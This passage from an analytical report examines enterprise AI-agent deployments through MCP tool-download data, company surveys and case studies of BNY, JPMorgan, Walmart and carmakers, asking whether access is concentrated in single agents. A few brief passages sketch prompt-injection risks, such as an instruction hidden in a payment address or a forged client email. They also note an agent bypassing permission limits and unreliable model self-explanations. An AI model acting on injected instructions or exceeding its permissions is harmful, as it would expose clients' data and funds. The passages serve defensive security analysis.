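Databricks also reports that organisations with "unified governance" put 12 times as many AI projects into production. The term means common rules for many systems, and a company can have these while every agent keeps separate permissions. It is also unclear whether governance leads to more projects, since a company with dozens of projects has more reason to buy governance software than a company with one.

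Some of the Databricks figures measure what agents do, which is more informative than counting them. Agents now create 80% of the databases on its platform and build 97% of the environments for testing and developing them. Microsoft reports that agents opened more than a third of pull requests, or proposed code changes, on GitHub by October. These figures show that companies have given agents permission to change technical systems on a large scale. They don't show whether the same agents can also read mail or customer records, which would let a mistake in one system cause a problem in another.

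### What 177,000 published tools show

The broadest public data on what agents can do comes from MCP. For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford examined tools that developers had published since the standard appeared. He searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mentioned an MCP server and had at least one star from a user, then added servers from Smithery, a public registry. After removing duplicates, documentation and unrelated code, he had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or about nine per server.

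Stein used an AI model to sort the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each checked 100 of the labels and agreed with about 80% of them. He then looked up how often developers had downloaded the servers.

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
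|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Developers publish more tools for reading than for acting, but action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. For servers published by registered companies, such as PayPal and GitHub, it rose from 21% to 71%.

Most of this growth came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. One browser tool can give an agent more access than five narrow ones, as with OpenAI's Dots, so the number of tools an agent has is a misleading measure of its access.

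Payment tools, which let agents spend money, also multiplied, from 47 servers in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. That is about a 34-fold increase, close to the 36-fold growth in published tools of all kinds over roughly the same period, so developers were apparently not adding payment tools faster than other tools.

#### From downloads to company use

These downloads are only loosely related to what companies do. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. Each download records an installation, so a developer who sets up the same server on ten new machines may be counted ten times, and an agent's later use of the server isn't counted. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

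His method may also exaggerate the share of action tools, because it counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has two tools for reading and eighteen for acting, one installation adds two to the reading total and eighteen to the action total, even if the agent only reads. Browser servers often have separate tools for clicking, typing and scrolling, so they may add disproportionately to the action total.

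Another feature of the method may instead understate the rise in action tools. For servers created before October 2025, Stein recorded the tools they had on 1 October 2025. A mail server that could only read messages in 2024 and gained a tool for sending them in 2025 therefore counts as able to send from the start. If many servers changed in this way, the true share of action tools in 2024 was lower than he estimates, and the rise was steeper.

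The data's largest limitation for studying workplace assistants is its sample. Software and IT tools make up 67% of the published tools, and servers devoted mainly to them account for 90% of server downloads. Tools for office and administrative occupations account for about 1% of tool downloads. The data excludes companies' private servers and misses ready-made connectors that employees add inside an assistant such as Claude, because adding them involves no download. These connectors matter most to a company deciding whether its assistant should read both mail and customer records.

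Even perfect download data would not show whether companies connect their tools to one assistant or to separate agents. Stein found that 84% of servers have tools for only one broad area of work, so an agent usually gains access across areas when somebody connects several servers to it. If a company installs a mail server and a finance server, the downloads look the same whether it connects both to one assistant or each to a separate agent.

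### Grants per agent, weighted by use

To show whether access is becoming more concentrated, a platform would have to publish how many systems each agent can reach, weighted by how much people use that agent. None of the counts above is reported this way, and the weighting can change the answer.

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents. One is a general assistant that reaches five systems and handles 90,000 sessions a month. The other 999 reach one system each and share 10,000 sessions. The average agent reaches (5 + 999) ÷ 1,000 systems, or almost exactly one, and the company looks thoroughly specialised. Weighting by sessions gives a different result:

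(90,000 × 5 + 10,000 × 1) ÷ 100,000 = 4.6 systems per session

An employee who starts a session at this company usually gets an agent with access to all five systems. The full distribution would be more useful than the average, because an average of 4.6 could also come from a company where most sessions reach four systems and a few reach ten.

Much of the necessary data already exists inside companies. Agent 365 lists each agent's data sources, custom actions and permissions, according to Microsoft's guidance. Since August 2026, administrators have also been able to export the number of agents and sessions each employee used over the previous 30 days, Microsoft announced. A preview feature shows which tools an agent calls most often. Microsoft's administrators already combine data on permissions, connectors and usage patterns to decide which agents to review first, so at least one very large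 company can do the calculation.

Other companies would find it harder, partly because the usage filters in Microsoft's map of agents work only for smaller customers. In one place Microsoft gives the limit as 4,000 agents and in another as 4,000 users, but either would exclude many of the companies with the most agents to sort. The tool-call data covers only agents that report their activity to Agent 365, and the software can count a single request as several calls because it includes the messages that set up a connection.

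In an early 2026 review of the field, Stein wrote that there was limited evidence on which environments agents access and how tightly companies restrict them. He cites a survey of people who build agents, in which 68% typically let an agent take no more than ten steps before a person intervened. This helps limit long chains of errors, but an agent could still read a forged invoice and pay it in two steps.

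A good measurement would also separate reading from writing and include calls between agents. When an agent uses an employee's delegated access, the measurement should count only the systems that the employee is allowed to use in each session.

Weighting by use gives a weight of zero to an agent that nobody has opened for six months, even if it still has its own account with access to finance systems. An attacker who steals its credentials can use that access. A company should therefore also check the unweighted list and remove permissions from agents that no longer need them.

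## What company surveys report

Most surveys that ask companies how they have arranged their agents come from firms with something to sell. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* uses a survey that the company ran with the research firm Material. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* presents findings from MuleSoft, the Salesforce business that connects software. Sinequa, which published *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, makes company search software and belongs to the AI group ChapsVision. The consultancies PwC and McKinsey have surveyed executives and other staff, PwC in 2025 and McKinsey most recently for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

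The main academic survey is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Most of its authors work at universities, though some work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Google, Amazon, SAP and other companies supported the work with gifts.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What the sponsor sells | Question about scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 308 US executives, April 2025 | Consulting and software to coordinate agents | How widely the company has adopted agents | 17% of adopters said in almost all workflows and functions |
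| Pan and colleagues | 306 people who build AI systems, July to October 2025 | Nothing | "how many steps or cycles can execute autonomously until user input is required?" | Ten or fewer in 68% of deployed systems |
| Salesforce | 1,050 IT managers in nine countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 staff, October to November 2025 | Agents and software to connect them | How many agents the organisation uses, and how many are isolated | 12 on average, half of them isolated |
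| Anthropic | Over 500 US technical leaders, late 2025 | AI models and an assistant | How complex the agents' work is | 57% have multi-stage work, including 16% with work across functions |
| Sinequa | 740 leaders in North America and Europe, at companies with at least 5,000 staff, March 2026 | Company search and agents | Which of six types describes the most advanced system | 29% chose one of the two agent types |
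| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Consulting | Whether the organisation is scaling agents, and in which functions | 40% of large organisations, 22% of smaller ones |

Each sponsor asked a different question, so the results don't form a trend. None shows which systems a single agent can read or change.

### How many companies have agents at all

Sinequa asked leaders to place their company's most advanced AI system on a scale of six types. From lowest to highest, these are a chatbot that only gives information, an assistant that knows one subject, an assistant with broad knowledge of the company, AI that follows a fixed workflow, a "true agent" that carries out tasks autonomously, and a multi-agent system in which several agents collaborate. Sinequa reports that 51% of companies say they have live agents, but only 24% run either of the top two types.

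In Sinequa's survey, 76% of companies claimed to have live agents, but between 24% and 29% had them by Sinequa's definition. Sinequa's text mislabels the 76% as the share of companies that call themselves "scaling" or "mature". Its chart gives 51% for that group and 76% for all companies with agents in live production. The chart must be right. Sinequa found that 46% of scaling or mature companies run one of the top two types. If scaling or mature companies were 76% of the sample, those running the top two types would be 35% of all respondents, more than the 29% who reported such systems at any stage. If they were 51% of the sample, the share would be 23.5%, which matches Sinequa's 24%.

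The scale ranks systems mainly by autonomy, so it is a poor guide to how much access they have. A company-wide assistant that can search mail, documents and customer records ranks below an agent that processes one kind of invoice. Each leader also reported only the most advanced system, so a company with 10,000 Copilot seats and one small multi-agent pilot would count as a multi-agent company.

Respondents didn't agree on what an agent is either. When Sinequa asked which abilities a system must have to count as one, 55% chose pursuing a goal and only 42% chose using tools to act in other systems. So more than half would apparently accept an agent that can't change anything outside itself. Sinequa also states that only 13% of leaders can easily tell an agent from a chatbot, but that figure is less reliable. It is the share who answered "No impact – can easily tell the difference" when asked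 whether misleading marketing had damaged their trust in AI. Leaders who could tell the difference but had still lost trust would have had to choose another answer.

Salesforce's low average of 12 agents per organisation (13 in the UK) is probably also due to how agents were defined. The July 2026 total for Microsoft's registry works out to roughly 400 or more per company. The registry figure is more recent and covers different companies, but the IT managers in Salesforce's survey were probably counting official projects, not the small agents that employees make for themselves. In the same survey, 83% of organisations said most or all of their teams had adopted agents. If that is true of organisations with only a dozen agents, many teams must share them.

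The two 2026 surveys differ even more. In March, 78% of Sinequa's respondents said they ran agents in IT operations or cybersecurity. In May and June, only 12% of McKinsey's respondents said they were scaling agents in IT, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Sinequa surveyed only large companies and asked about running agents, a less demanding standard than scaling them. Its 78% is about three times the share of companies that Sinequa says have true agents, so many respondents must have counted simpler tools as agents.

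Even basic adoption figures depend on the method. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) notes that nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, while 55.9% of the US businesses whose payments Ramp tracks paid for an AI product in September. He warns against treating the two figures as measures of the same thing.

### Agents within one department and across several

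Anthropic's survey deals most directly with work that crosses departments. It found that 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage work, including 16% that used them for what Anthropic calls cross-functional or end-to-end processes. The other 41% presumably kept their multi-stage work within one function. The survey also found that 29% planned to use agents in cross-functional projects in 2026, though those plans may not lead to working systems.

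A cross-functional process doesn't require an agent with access to every department's systems. One of Anthropic's examples is managing a contract from the legal department through to procurement. A company could give a single agent access to both departments' systems, or have a legal agent pass the approved contract to a procurement agent that can't open the legal files. Companies with either setup would give the same answer to Anthropic's survey.

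Anthropic concludes that organisations are starting to treat agents as "enterprise-wide infrastructure rather than department-specific tools". It bases this on the range of uses that leaders planned for the next year. Research and reporting came first, at 56%, followed by supply chains, product development and financial planning. A company could use a separate agent for each of these jobs, so the plans show that agents are spreading to more departments but not that companies are merging them.

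McKinsey's surveys suggest that most companies with agents still use them in only a few functions. McKinsey (2025) found that most organisations scaling agents did so in only one or two functions, and that no more than 10% of organisations were scaling them in any single function. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues reported that the share of large organisations scaling agents had risen from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller ones had stayed at 22%. According to IDM, IT was the most common function, at 12%, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%. Manufacturing was the least common, at 3%.

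These figures allow a rough estimate of how far agents have spread within each organisation. Large organisations supplied 36% of the responses, so the share scaling agents anywhere was about

0.36 × 40% + 0.64 × 22% ≈ 28%

In McKinsey's survey, 28% of organisations scale agents somewhere, and 12% do so in IT, the most common function. This suggests that fewer than half of the organisations scaling agents do so in IT. The estimate is approximate because McKinsey weights its results by each country's share of the world economy.

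A survey organised by department is better at finding agents that belong to one department than at finding general assistants. If every employee has an assistant that searches the company's documents, a respondent might report it under knowledge management, under every function, or not as an agent at all. The 11% for knowledge management may therefore include some general assistants.

PwC says that few businesses connect agents across workflows and functions, but it gives no percentage and bases the statement on its consulting work rather than its survey data. In the survey, 17% of respondents whose companies had adopted agents said they had done so fully in almost all workflows and functions, which seems to conflict with that statement. PwC is sceptical of such answers and suggests that they often reflect excitement about what agents could do.

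Deloitte similarly writes that, for the most part, only select industry leaders coordinate autonomous agents across several parts of a business, citing a newspaper article about Walmart. Its own 2025 survey of nearly 550 US leaders measured how mature respondents thought their companies' automation was, not how many companies coordinate agents this way. Eighty percent said they had mature capabilities in basic automation, compared with 28% for automation that also involved AI agents.

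Deloitte also quotes a February 2025 forecast from the research firm Gartner that 33% of business software applications will include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. If the forecast is right, companies will have many more agents built into particular applications, most of them probably specific to one function. But the forecast is about what software makers will include in their products, and customers may leave those agents switched off or use a general assistant to control them.

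### What "multi-agent" can mean

A company could reasonably call itself multi-agent if it has twelve agents that never communicate, agents that constantly call each other, or a single assistant with several sub-agents under the same account. The growth in multi-agent systems that Databricks reports is ambiguous in the same way.

Sinequa's results suggest that respondents use the term in different ways. Only 11% of companies said their most advanced system was multi-agent, but Sinequa lists the ability to resolve conflicts between agents among the most widely deployed controls, at 52%. Some respondents may have exaggerated. Others may have been thinking of two separate agents that can conflict by changing the same customer record, even if neither can call the other.

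Salesforce found that half of agents worked in "isolated silos" and the rest were part of a multi-agent system. It says this isolation causes disconnected workflows and duplicated automation. But isolation can be an advantage for security.

The split still doesn't show which half is riskier, because Salesforce's distinction is about connections between agents, not each agent's own permissions. Suppose a company matches Salesforce's average, with six connected agents and six isolated ones. If each connected agent has access to one system of its own and can call the other five agents, there are 6 × 5 = 30 routes between systems. If each isolated agent has access to three systems, it has 3 × 2 = 6 routes, so the six isolated agents have 36 in total, more than the connected ones.

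The number of models a system uses is also a poor guide to how many agents it has. Pan and colleagues found that 59% of deployed systems used more than one model, based on 22 answers. But a single voice agent might use one model for speech and another for text, and a company might keep an old model running because a newer one broke its workflow.

### What people who build agents report

Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build AI systems and interviewed 20 teams. Builders are more likely than executives to know what an agent can do. Survey respondents who worked on several systems described only one, either the one they knew best or the one closest to wide use. The results therefore describe individual systems, 86 of which were in production or pilot use, and can't show how many agents a company has.

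Most of these agents had narrow jobs. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the team had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance agent looks up a patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each task but can't change the order or the overall aim. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

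Many teams also limited what their agents could change. Six gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates failures in computer systems and writes reports, and engineers make the repairs. Three teams kept their agents in test environments away from live systems, and another let its agent use production tools only through a restricted software layer.

Reading access was broader. Of the 29 respondents who answered a question about data, 20 said that their system retrieved confidential or sensitive information.

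Executives in PwC's survey were also more likely to trust agents with data analysis (38%) than with financial transactions (20%). These figures measure trust, and a company may still let agents do tasks its executives don't trust them with.

The academic survey is good evidence that developers of successful agents often restrict them on purpose, but weaker evidence of how common the practice is. The researchers found respondents through agent conferences, an online course and their own professional networks, and they warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. The survey might miss a company that buys Copilot for its whole staff, because none of its employees built the product. The research also ended in November 2025, before most of the assistants described earlier could carry out whole tasks across several systems.

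### What respondents know and what sponsors sell

An executive may know that her company has an agent without knowing what it can access. In Sinequa's survey, only 34% reported controls that manage identity and access separately for agents, and 30% had no consistent way to handle agents' rights to data. Salesforce reported that 54% of organisations had a central framework for governing agents, with formal oversight. In many of the rest, a manager checking an agent's permissions before answering a survey might not find one person or list that covered them all.

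Engineers can be wrong about permissions too. One team in the academic study gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but reported that the agent could still get around those limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. Someone describing the intended design would have said that the agent had delegated access, which was only partly true.

Survey sponsors influence which questions are asked and what the answers seem to mean. Salesforce, which sells data integration, reports that 96% of IT managers think agents' success depends on seamless data integration across all systems. Few managers would say integration doesn't matter, so the result doesn't show how much integration they want or which systems they would rather keep separate.

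Executives in PwC's survey most often named cybersecurity and cost as challenges, at 34% each, while 19% named connecting agents across applications and workflows. PwC dismissed the top answers as mostly "safe excuses" and treated the least common ones as the real challenges. Later on the same page, it promotes its own software for connecting agents. PwC may be right that companies struggle with connecting agents more than they admit, but its survey doesn't show this.

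Sinequa's report argues that rivals exaggerate what their agents can do and that agents need better access to company knowledge. Sinequa had an interest in reaching both conclusions. The report's editing also calls for some caution. The text says 43% of leaders cite unreliable answers as a barrier, but the chart beside it says 78%. The chart seems to repeat the percentages from an earlier chart about departments.

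These interests don't make every count wrong. Anthropic benefits from showing progress towards complex work, but found only 16% had reached cross-functional processes.

### What the surveys support

Together, the surveys moderately support the view that companies run agents within particular departments. McKinsey found this at many kinds of companies, and the academic interviews show that developers choose narrow tasks for practical reasons. The surveys also show interest in connecting agents, mostly as plans.

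The best survey evidence of broad access comes from Sinequa. A quarter of its respondents said their AI could retrieve information from many sources across the company, while 10% used a single repository. Among companies with true agents in production, 49% had either this company-wide retrieval or a version that also handles images and audio, about 15 percentage points more than in the whole sample. Companies with more autonomous agents are therefore more likely to have AI with broad reading access. But the survey doesn't show whether the agents themselves have that access, or whether they can change anything in the systems they read.

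Companies could well be doing both, using a general assistant to search widely and narrower agents to do particular jobs. The surveys don't show that companies are giving one agent the permissions that several used to have. They are also too early to measure the effects of Dots and Google's universal agent, which arrived in autumn 2026.

A better survey would ask one question about permissions:

> For each of the three AI systems that ran the most sessions at your company last month, which of mail, documents, customer records, finance and code could it read in a typical session, and which could it change, including through other agents?

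A company whose most-used assistant could read all five systems and change three of them would have concentrated access. If its three most-used AI tools were a mail assistant, a sales agent and a coding agent, each limited to one of the five systems, its access would be separate, even if employees opened all three tools in the same window. Surveying the same companies again a year later would show whether their access was becoming more concentrated or more separate.

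The person who administers the agents should answer the survey while checking the permission records. The survey should also accept "don't know" for each system and publish how many respondents chose it. If a third of administrators didn't know whether their most-used agent could change finance records, a security team would find that more useful than another average agent count.

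## What named organisations have deployed

Some companies have given details of their AI systems that surveys don't cover, such as which systems an agent reads and whose account it uses. The US bank BNY has given the most detail. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz have published enough to show roughly how they divide work between assistants and agents.

| Deployment | Systems it reaches | What it can change | Whose rights it uses | Users | Separate agents |
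|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNY's Eliza platform | Mail, Teams, SharePoint, customer records, market data | Unclear | Unclear | About 50,000 | Nearly 140 "digital employees" |
| BNY's digital employees | Systems of the team they work in | Payments, replies and code, mostly after human review | Their own | Supervisors and their teams | Each is itself a bundle of agents |
| JPMorgan's LLM Suite | Bank databases and applications | Unclear | Unclear | 230,000 to 250,000 | More than 450 AI uses in production |
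| Walmart's Associate agent | Schedules, sales data, benefits | Leave applications | Unclear | Unclear | Specialists behind it, plus small agents that staff build |
| Volkswagen's Copilot | Mail, files, meetings, chats | Depends on the plugins enabled | The employee's | Over 330,000 | Over 26,000 active in a month |
| Mercedes-Benz's Copilot | Internal data and knowledge sources | Depends on the plugins enabled | The employee's | About 90,000 | The company's own agents, planned |

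The carmakers' entries under "whose rights" are based on how Copilot's chat works for every customer. For the other companies' assistants, it is unclear whose rights apply.

### BNY's digital employees

The bank BNY uses the term "digital employee" for a bundle of agents with its own login and email address. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) distinguishes these bundles from agents that do one specific task. According to Microsoft's profile of the bank, each digital employee also has a number in the staff directory and a human supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

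The first digital employee for payments had one job, repairing addresses on cross-border transactions. If a vendor's address is given only as "York", the digital employee uses a mapping service to determine whether this means the York in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Microsoft reports that checks which used to take five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%.

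BNY's address-checking digital employee reads text from outside the bank, so an attacker could hide an instruction in an address. The instruction would achieve little if the digital employee can only propose corrections to a reviewer, but its account may have broader permissions than its job requires. Fast Company (2025) reported that BNY separates digital employees' data access by team for security reasons, and that their logins let them use the same tools as human workers. The address checker might therefore be able to open anything a payments clerk can.

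Another digital employee answers clients' questions about payments, which requires more access. When a fund manager in Hong Kong emails to ask why a transfer hasn't settled, the digital employee reads the message, collects records from several systems and drafts a reply for a human manager to review. Suppose it can read mail and three record systems but can only draft messages. Counted as in the five-system example, there are then three routes from confidential records to an outgoing email, and the human manager's review is the safeguard on all of them. A forged email could ask for another client's details, and the reviewer would have to notice that they didn't belong in the reply.

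There is some evidence that BNY's reviewers don't approve work automatically. Microsoft describes a period when they kept sending back correct work from the payments digital employee because they were used to the old process. The team responded with coaching and retraining. This probably made the process faster, but a bank that trains reviewers to reject less has to make sure they still catch real errors.

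#### How their access has grown

In July 2025, Fast Company wrote that BNY hoped to give its digital employees email and Teams access so they could contact a manager about problems they couldn't solve. By October, Axios described email as standard for the digital employees. The July article also said a manager had to approve any code fix. In December, Microsoft wrote that one digital engineer could write and implement simple improvements itself. BNY may have relaxed the rule for minor fixes, or Microsoft may have left out the approval step.

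At Ignite in November 2026, Microsoft said it had completed a first "agentic" trade in US Treasury bonds with BNY, according to NEX Panamá. An agent allowed to trade bonds can do much more harm than one allowed to correct an address, but NEX Panamá doesn't say what these agents could do without a person involved.

The number of digital employees at BNY has stayed small. Microsoft put it at 150 in December 2025 and at nearly 140 in its later profile. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* gives more than 130, up from 70 less than a year earlier. The figures may differ because of rounding, or because BNY has retired or combined some digital employees. Each has about two dozen skills, according to Briefly's *BNY's CEO on the firm's newest crop of managers*, a summary of an interview. A digital employee with that many skills may still be narrow, because a skill need not bring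 access to another system.

#### Eliza, the broad platform beside them

BNY's other staff use Eliza, an internal platform that offers models from several suppliers. Forrester says 97% of the bank, about 50,000 people, use it. Eliza connects to Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and customer records through Microsoft Graph. Fortune (2025) reported that a September 2025 update focused on giving employees access to data from different parts of the bank and live market data so they could answer clients faster. Roughly half the workforce also has a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, so many employees have two assistants that can access their mail and documents.

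Employees also build agents on Eliza. Forrester reports that more than one in three has made one, which would be over 16,000 people, while OpenAI puts the number of employees building agents at 20,000. BNY distinguishes these individual agents from its "AI solutions" and digital employees in *AI In the Next Phase*. The 140 digital employees are closely supervised, but they are far outnumbered by the individual agents, about which the bank has disclosed less.

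### JPMorgan's LLM Suite

JPMorgan has gone further than BNY in building its own general assistant. When the bank offered LLM Suite to many employees in asset and wealth management in July 2024, the tool could help with writing, spreadsheets and summaries but had no specific knowledge of their division, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan staff now have an AI research analyst* (2024). LLM Suite reached 200,000 users within eight months. The bank then planned to add more internal data and create agents that could carry out a series of actions. Derek Waldron, its chief analytics officer, called the goal an "AI hub for employees".

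In American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*, Waldron says the bank bet on giving the whole firm high-quality self-service tools connected to its own systems. Connections to the bank's databases and applications were critical to LLM Suite's development. This is a reason to give an assistant broad access to those systems, as well as to offer employees a single chat window.

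Usage figures for LLM Suite vary. CeFPro reports that about 250,000 employees have access, excluding branch and call-centre staff, and that roughly half use it daily, which would be about 125,000 people. AI News (2025) gives 200,000 daily users, but may have misread the bank's count of people it had signed up. Most recently, Marr (2026) says in *How JPMorgan Chase Is Building The AI-Powered Bank Of The Future* that more than 230,000 employees use it, but doesn't say how often.

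Marr lists uses that include drafting reports, automating compliance, spotting fraud, analysing markets and supporting customers. Giving one agent permissions for all of these would be alarming in a bank, so LLM Suite is more likely a platform for many applications, each with its own access, although "connected to JPMorganChase systems" could describe either arrangement. JPMorgan also had more than 450 AI uses in production by December 2025. A use isn't necessarily an agent, but the bank seems to have kept building systems for particular jobs while its general assistant spread.

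JPMorgan has been more cautious about agents that work unattended. In *Bank to deploy more powerful agents this year*, Waldron says that long-running agents weren't ready for corporate use because of security concerns, though he expected the bank to have them in 2026. The article also describes AI in the private bank that screens markets, clients' positions and research overnight, so that bankers can spend more time with clients. Such a system needs to read a lot of confidential data but doesn't need permission to place trades.

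### Walmart's four super agents

In July 2025, Walmart decided to group its many existing agents under four "super agents". Sparky serves shoppers, Marty serves suppliers and advertisers, and the other two serve Walmart's staff and its software developers. Suresh Kumar, Walmart's technology chief, wrote that many agents "can quickly become overwhelming and confusing" even if each is useful (IT Brew, 2025).

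Walmart's *All in on Agents* calls the four agents "entry points", and Fortune (2025) reports that they pass tasks to more specialised agents. One specialised agent behind the Associate agent answers questions about benefits, and another gives leaders workforce data, according to Trade Magazin's *Walmart bets big on AI with ‘super agent’ strategy*. Employees can also build and share small "nano agents" in as little as a week. CX Dive reports that Walmart planned to keep adding specialised agents, so the number of agents could grow even though each group of users had one place to start.

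Walmart meant its Associate agent to perform tasks as well as answer questions. PYMNTS's *Walmart Amps Up Agentic AI Saying ‘Customers Are Ready’* describes workers using it to apply for parental leave and merchants to look up sales data. According to eWeek's *Walmart’s Simplifying Shopping & Operations With AI ‘Super Agents’*, Sparky was already live, and Walmart expected to have the Associate agent in 2026. In its own 2026 account, Walmart kept the four-agent framework, said many of its copilot tools had become "assistive agents", and planned to give them more autonomy. It had also announced integrations with ChatGPT and Gemini, so some shoppers may reach Walmart through another company's assistant.

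How well this arrangement separates access depends on what each super agent does with the answers it receives. For example, the Associate agent might be able to call four specialists, for schedules, benefits, leave and sales. If it sends each request to one specialist and shows the answer directly to the employee, no information passes between the four. If it keeps every answer and uses it in later requests to the others, information from each specialist can reach the other three, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 routes.

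Dividing assistants by user group also helps keep shoppers' text away from personnel data, as long as Sparky and the Associate agent don't share specialist agents carelessly. For example, suppliers and Walmart's own merchants both need sales figures. If Marty and the Associate agent call the same sales agent, that agent has to check who each request comes from, or one supplier could get another's figures.

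### Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz

Volkswagen introduced Copilot in stages, starting with Copilot Chat, which had more than 300,000 monthly users across the group. In October 2026, Microsoft announced that Volkswagen was moving more than 330,000 employees to Copilot with Work IQ, according to WinFuture's *Copilot als Rettung für VW?* (2026). This is about half of Volkswagen's roughly 660,000 employees. A month later, Microsoft still described the rollout as under way, so some of these employees may not have had full access yet.

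The second stage matters more for access than the number of users does, because Work IQ draws on employees' mail, files, meetings and chats. WinFuture describes Volkswagen's earlier tools as simple chatbots. Staff in engineering, production, procurement and sales all use the new tools, each with their own permissions.

Volkswagen uses a general assistant alongside other agents. People Matters' *Volkswagen brings AI Copilot to 330,000 employees amid reported pay freeze plan* reports that more than 26,000 agents were active across the group in the month before the Copilot announcement, or about one for every 13 employees with Copilot.

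Some of Volkswagen's engineering tools are so specialised that merging them into an office assistant would make little sense. UC Today describes GHOST, which tests software in car infotainment systems by operating the controls as a person would, and has no obvious need for access to employees' email. Microsoft (2025) announced that Volkswagen had also worked with it and the software company PTC to put Copilot inside Codebeamer, a program for managing the development of complex products. Engineers use this version within their own software, so it can help with their work without being part of a company-wide chat.

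Volkswagen also plans to expand its "Intelligent Data Foundation", which is meant to make information from across the group easier to find and use. Its 26,000 agents could eventually share data through it, as well as through Microsoft IQ. Microsoft hasn't published measured productivity gains from the rollout.

Mercedes-Benz chose the same assistant and says that standardising on one system across the group reduces complexity and operating costs, gives employees a shared platform for learning, and lets it test and spread new applications faster. Esslinger Zeitung's *Mercedes bringt KI in jedes Büro* puts the number of office workplaces at around 90,000. It adds that the rollout will also give Mercedes the technical basis to distribute its own agents. Mercedes therefore expects to use more agents alongside the single assistant.

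### Announcements that give little more than seat counts

Accenture, the largest known Copilot customer, has disclosed little about how it uses the product. Reuters' *Accenture Rolling Out Microsoft Copilot to All 743K Staff* (April 2026) reported that all of the consultancy's roughly 743,000 employees would get Copilot. Accenture said 97% of staff in an internal survey of 200,000 users found that Copilot helped them finish routine tasks up to 15 times faster. These are the employees' own estimates, and "up to" gives only the maximum, so typical gains could be much smaller.

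Microsoft (2026) reports that three Indian IT companies, Infosys, TCS and Wipro, each expanded to more than 100,000 Copilot licences in under six months. In an interview by Shinde, *India becoming global template for AI at scale, says Puneet Chandok*, Microsoft's head for India and South Asia put usage at 91% at Infosys and daily usage at 86% at TCS, and said Wipro's staff had built 29,000 agents. That is almost one agent for every three Copilot licences, far more than at Volkswagen, whose figure counts agents in use rather than agents built.

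Barclays expanded Copilot from 15,000 employees to 100,000 and linked it to its existing staff productivity tool. The bank's co-chief operating officer said this simplified how people work, Technology Magazine (2026) reports. Estée Lauder has extended Copilot to more than 14,000 employees, and Porsche bought 13,000 licences after a trial with 1,000 people, according to Esslinger Zeitung's *Porsches Offensive*.

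These numbers show that large employers are willing to buy a general assistant for most or all of their office staff, but not whether they have connected it to finance or customer records, let it change those records, or replaced other agents with it.

### What companies merge, and why

The most common arrangement among these companies is a general assistant for office work alongside other agents. BNY separates the two most clearly, because its payment systems have their own accounts, supervisors and review steps. Volkswagen also has both, but there is less evidence of how it limits its agents. JPMorgan has made its general assistant central while continuing to build systems for specific jobs.

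Walmart instead gives each user group its own entry point, with specialist agents behind it. This suits a retailer because shoppers, suppliers and store staff need different things and should see different data. At a bank or carmaker, most of an assistant's users are employees, whose existing permissions largely determine what data they can see.

Companies mostly give practical reasons for merging their AI tools. Walmart wanted to avoid confusing people, Mercedes-Benz to reduce complexity and costs, and Barclays to simplify work. A company can achieve much of this with one interface or one supplier, without giving any single agent more permissions. JPMorgan is the exception, because it considered connections to the bank's systems essential to its tool's value.

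The reasons for keeping agents separate have more to do with access. BNY kept its payment agent's job narrow because a misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer, and Microsoft says this narrow scope makes such agents trustworthy and auditable at BNY. Forrester adds that limited privileges, continuous monitoring and complete logs are mandatory for a bank as important as BNY. BNY also records each digital employee's stated reasons for its actions. These records may help auditors, though a model's explanation of why it acted isn't always accurate.

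BNY and JPMorgan each give tens of thousands of employees broad assistants, even though both banks operate under strict rules. They seem most cautious about agents that could move money or work for a long time without supervision.

### Which companies we hear about

Most of the detail about these deployments comes from organisations with a reason to present them as successes. Microsoft and OpenAI supply BNY with technology. Forrester worked with the bank for months and uses its article to promote a longer case study and its advisory service. Accenture and the Indian IT companies install software for clients, so a large internal rollout also serves as advertising.

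The sample is also small. Accenture, the three Indian companies, Volkswagen, Barclays and Mercedes-Benz have announced about 1.56 million Copilot seats between them, roughly 5% of the more than 30 million that Microsoft had sold by July 2026. Cases where a company tried a broad assistant and went back to separate tools would be very informative, but neither the company nor its supplier has much reason to publicise them.

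The selection also affects which arrangements look common. A vendor can announce a deployment of 330,000 seats, but few people will write about a finance department that gave an invoice agent access to one folder. BNY's few narrow agents probably get attention because they have names, avatars and managers. Many other companies may run similar agents under ordinary service accounts without publicising them.

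Permissions are the hardest detail to obtain, because companies keep them private for security. A company that discovers its assistant has too much access also has good reason to fix the problem without disclosing it.

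## Experiments comparing one agent with several

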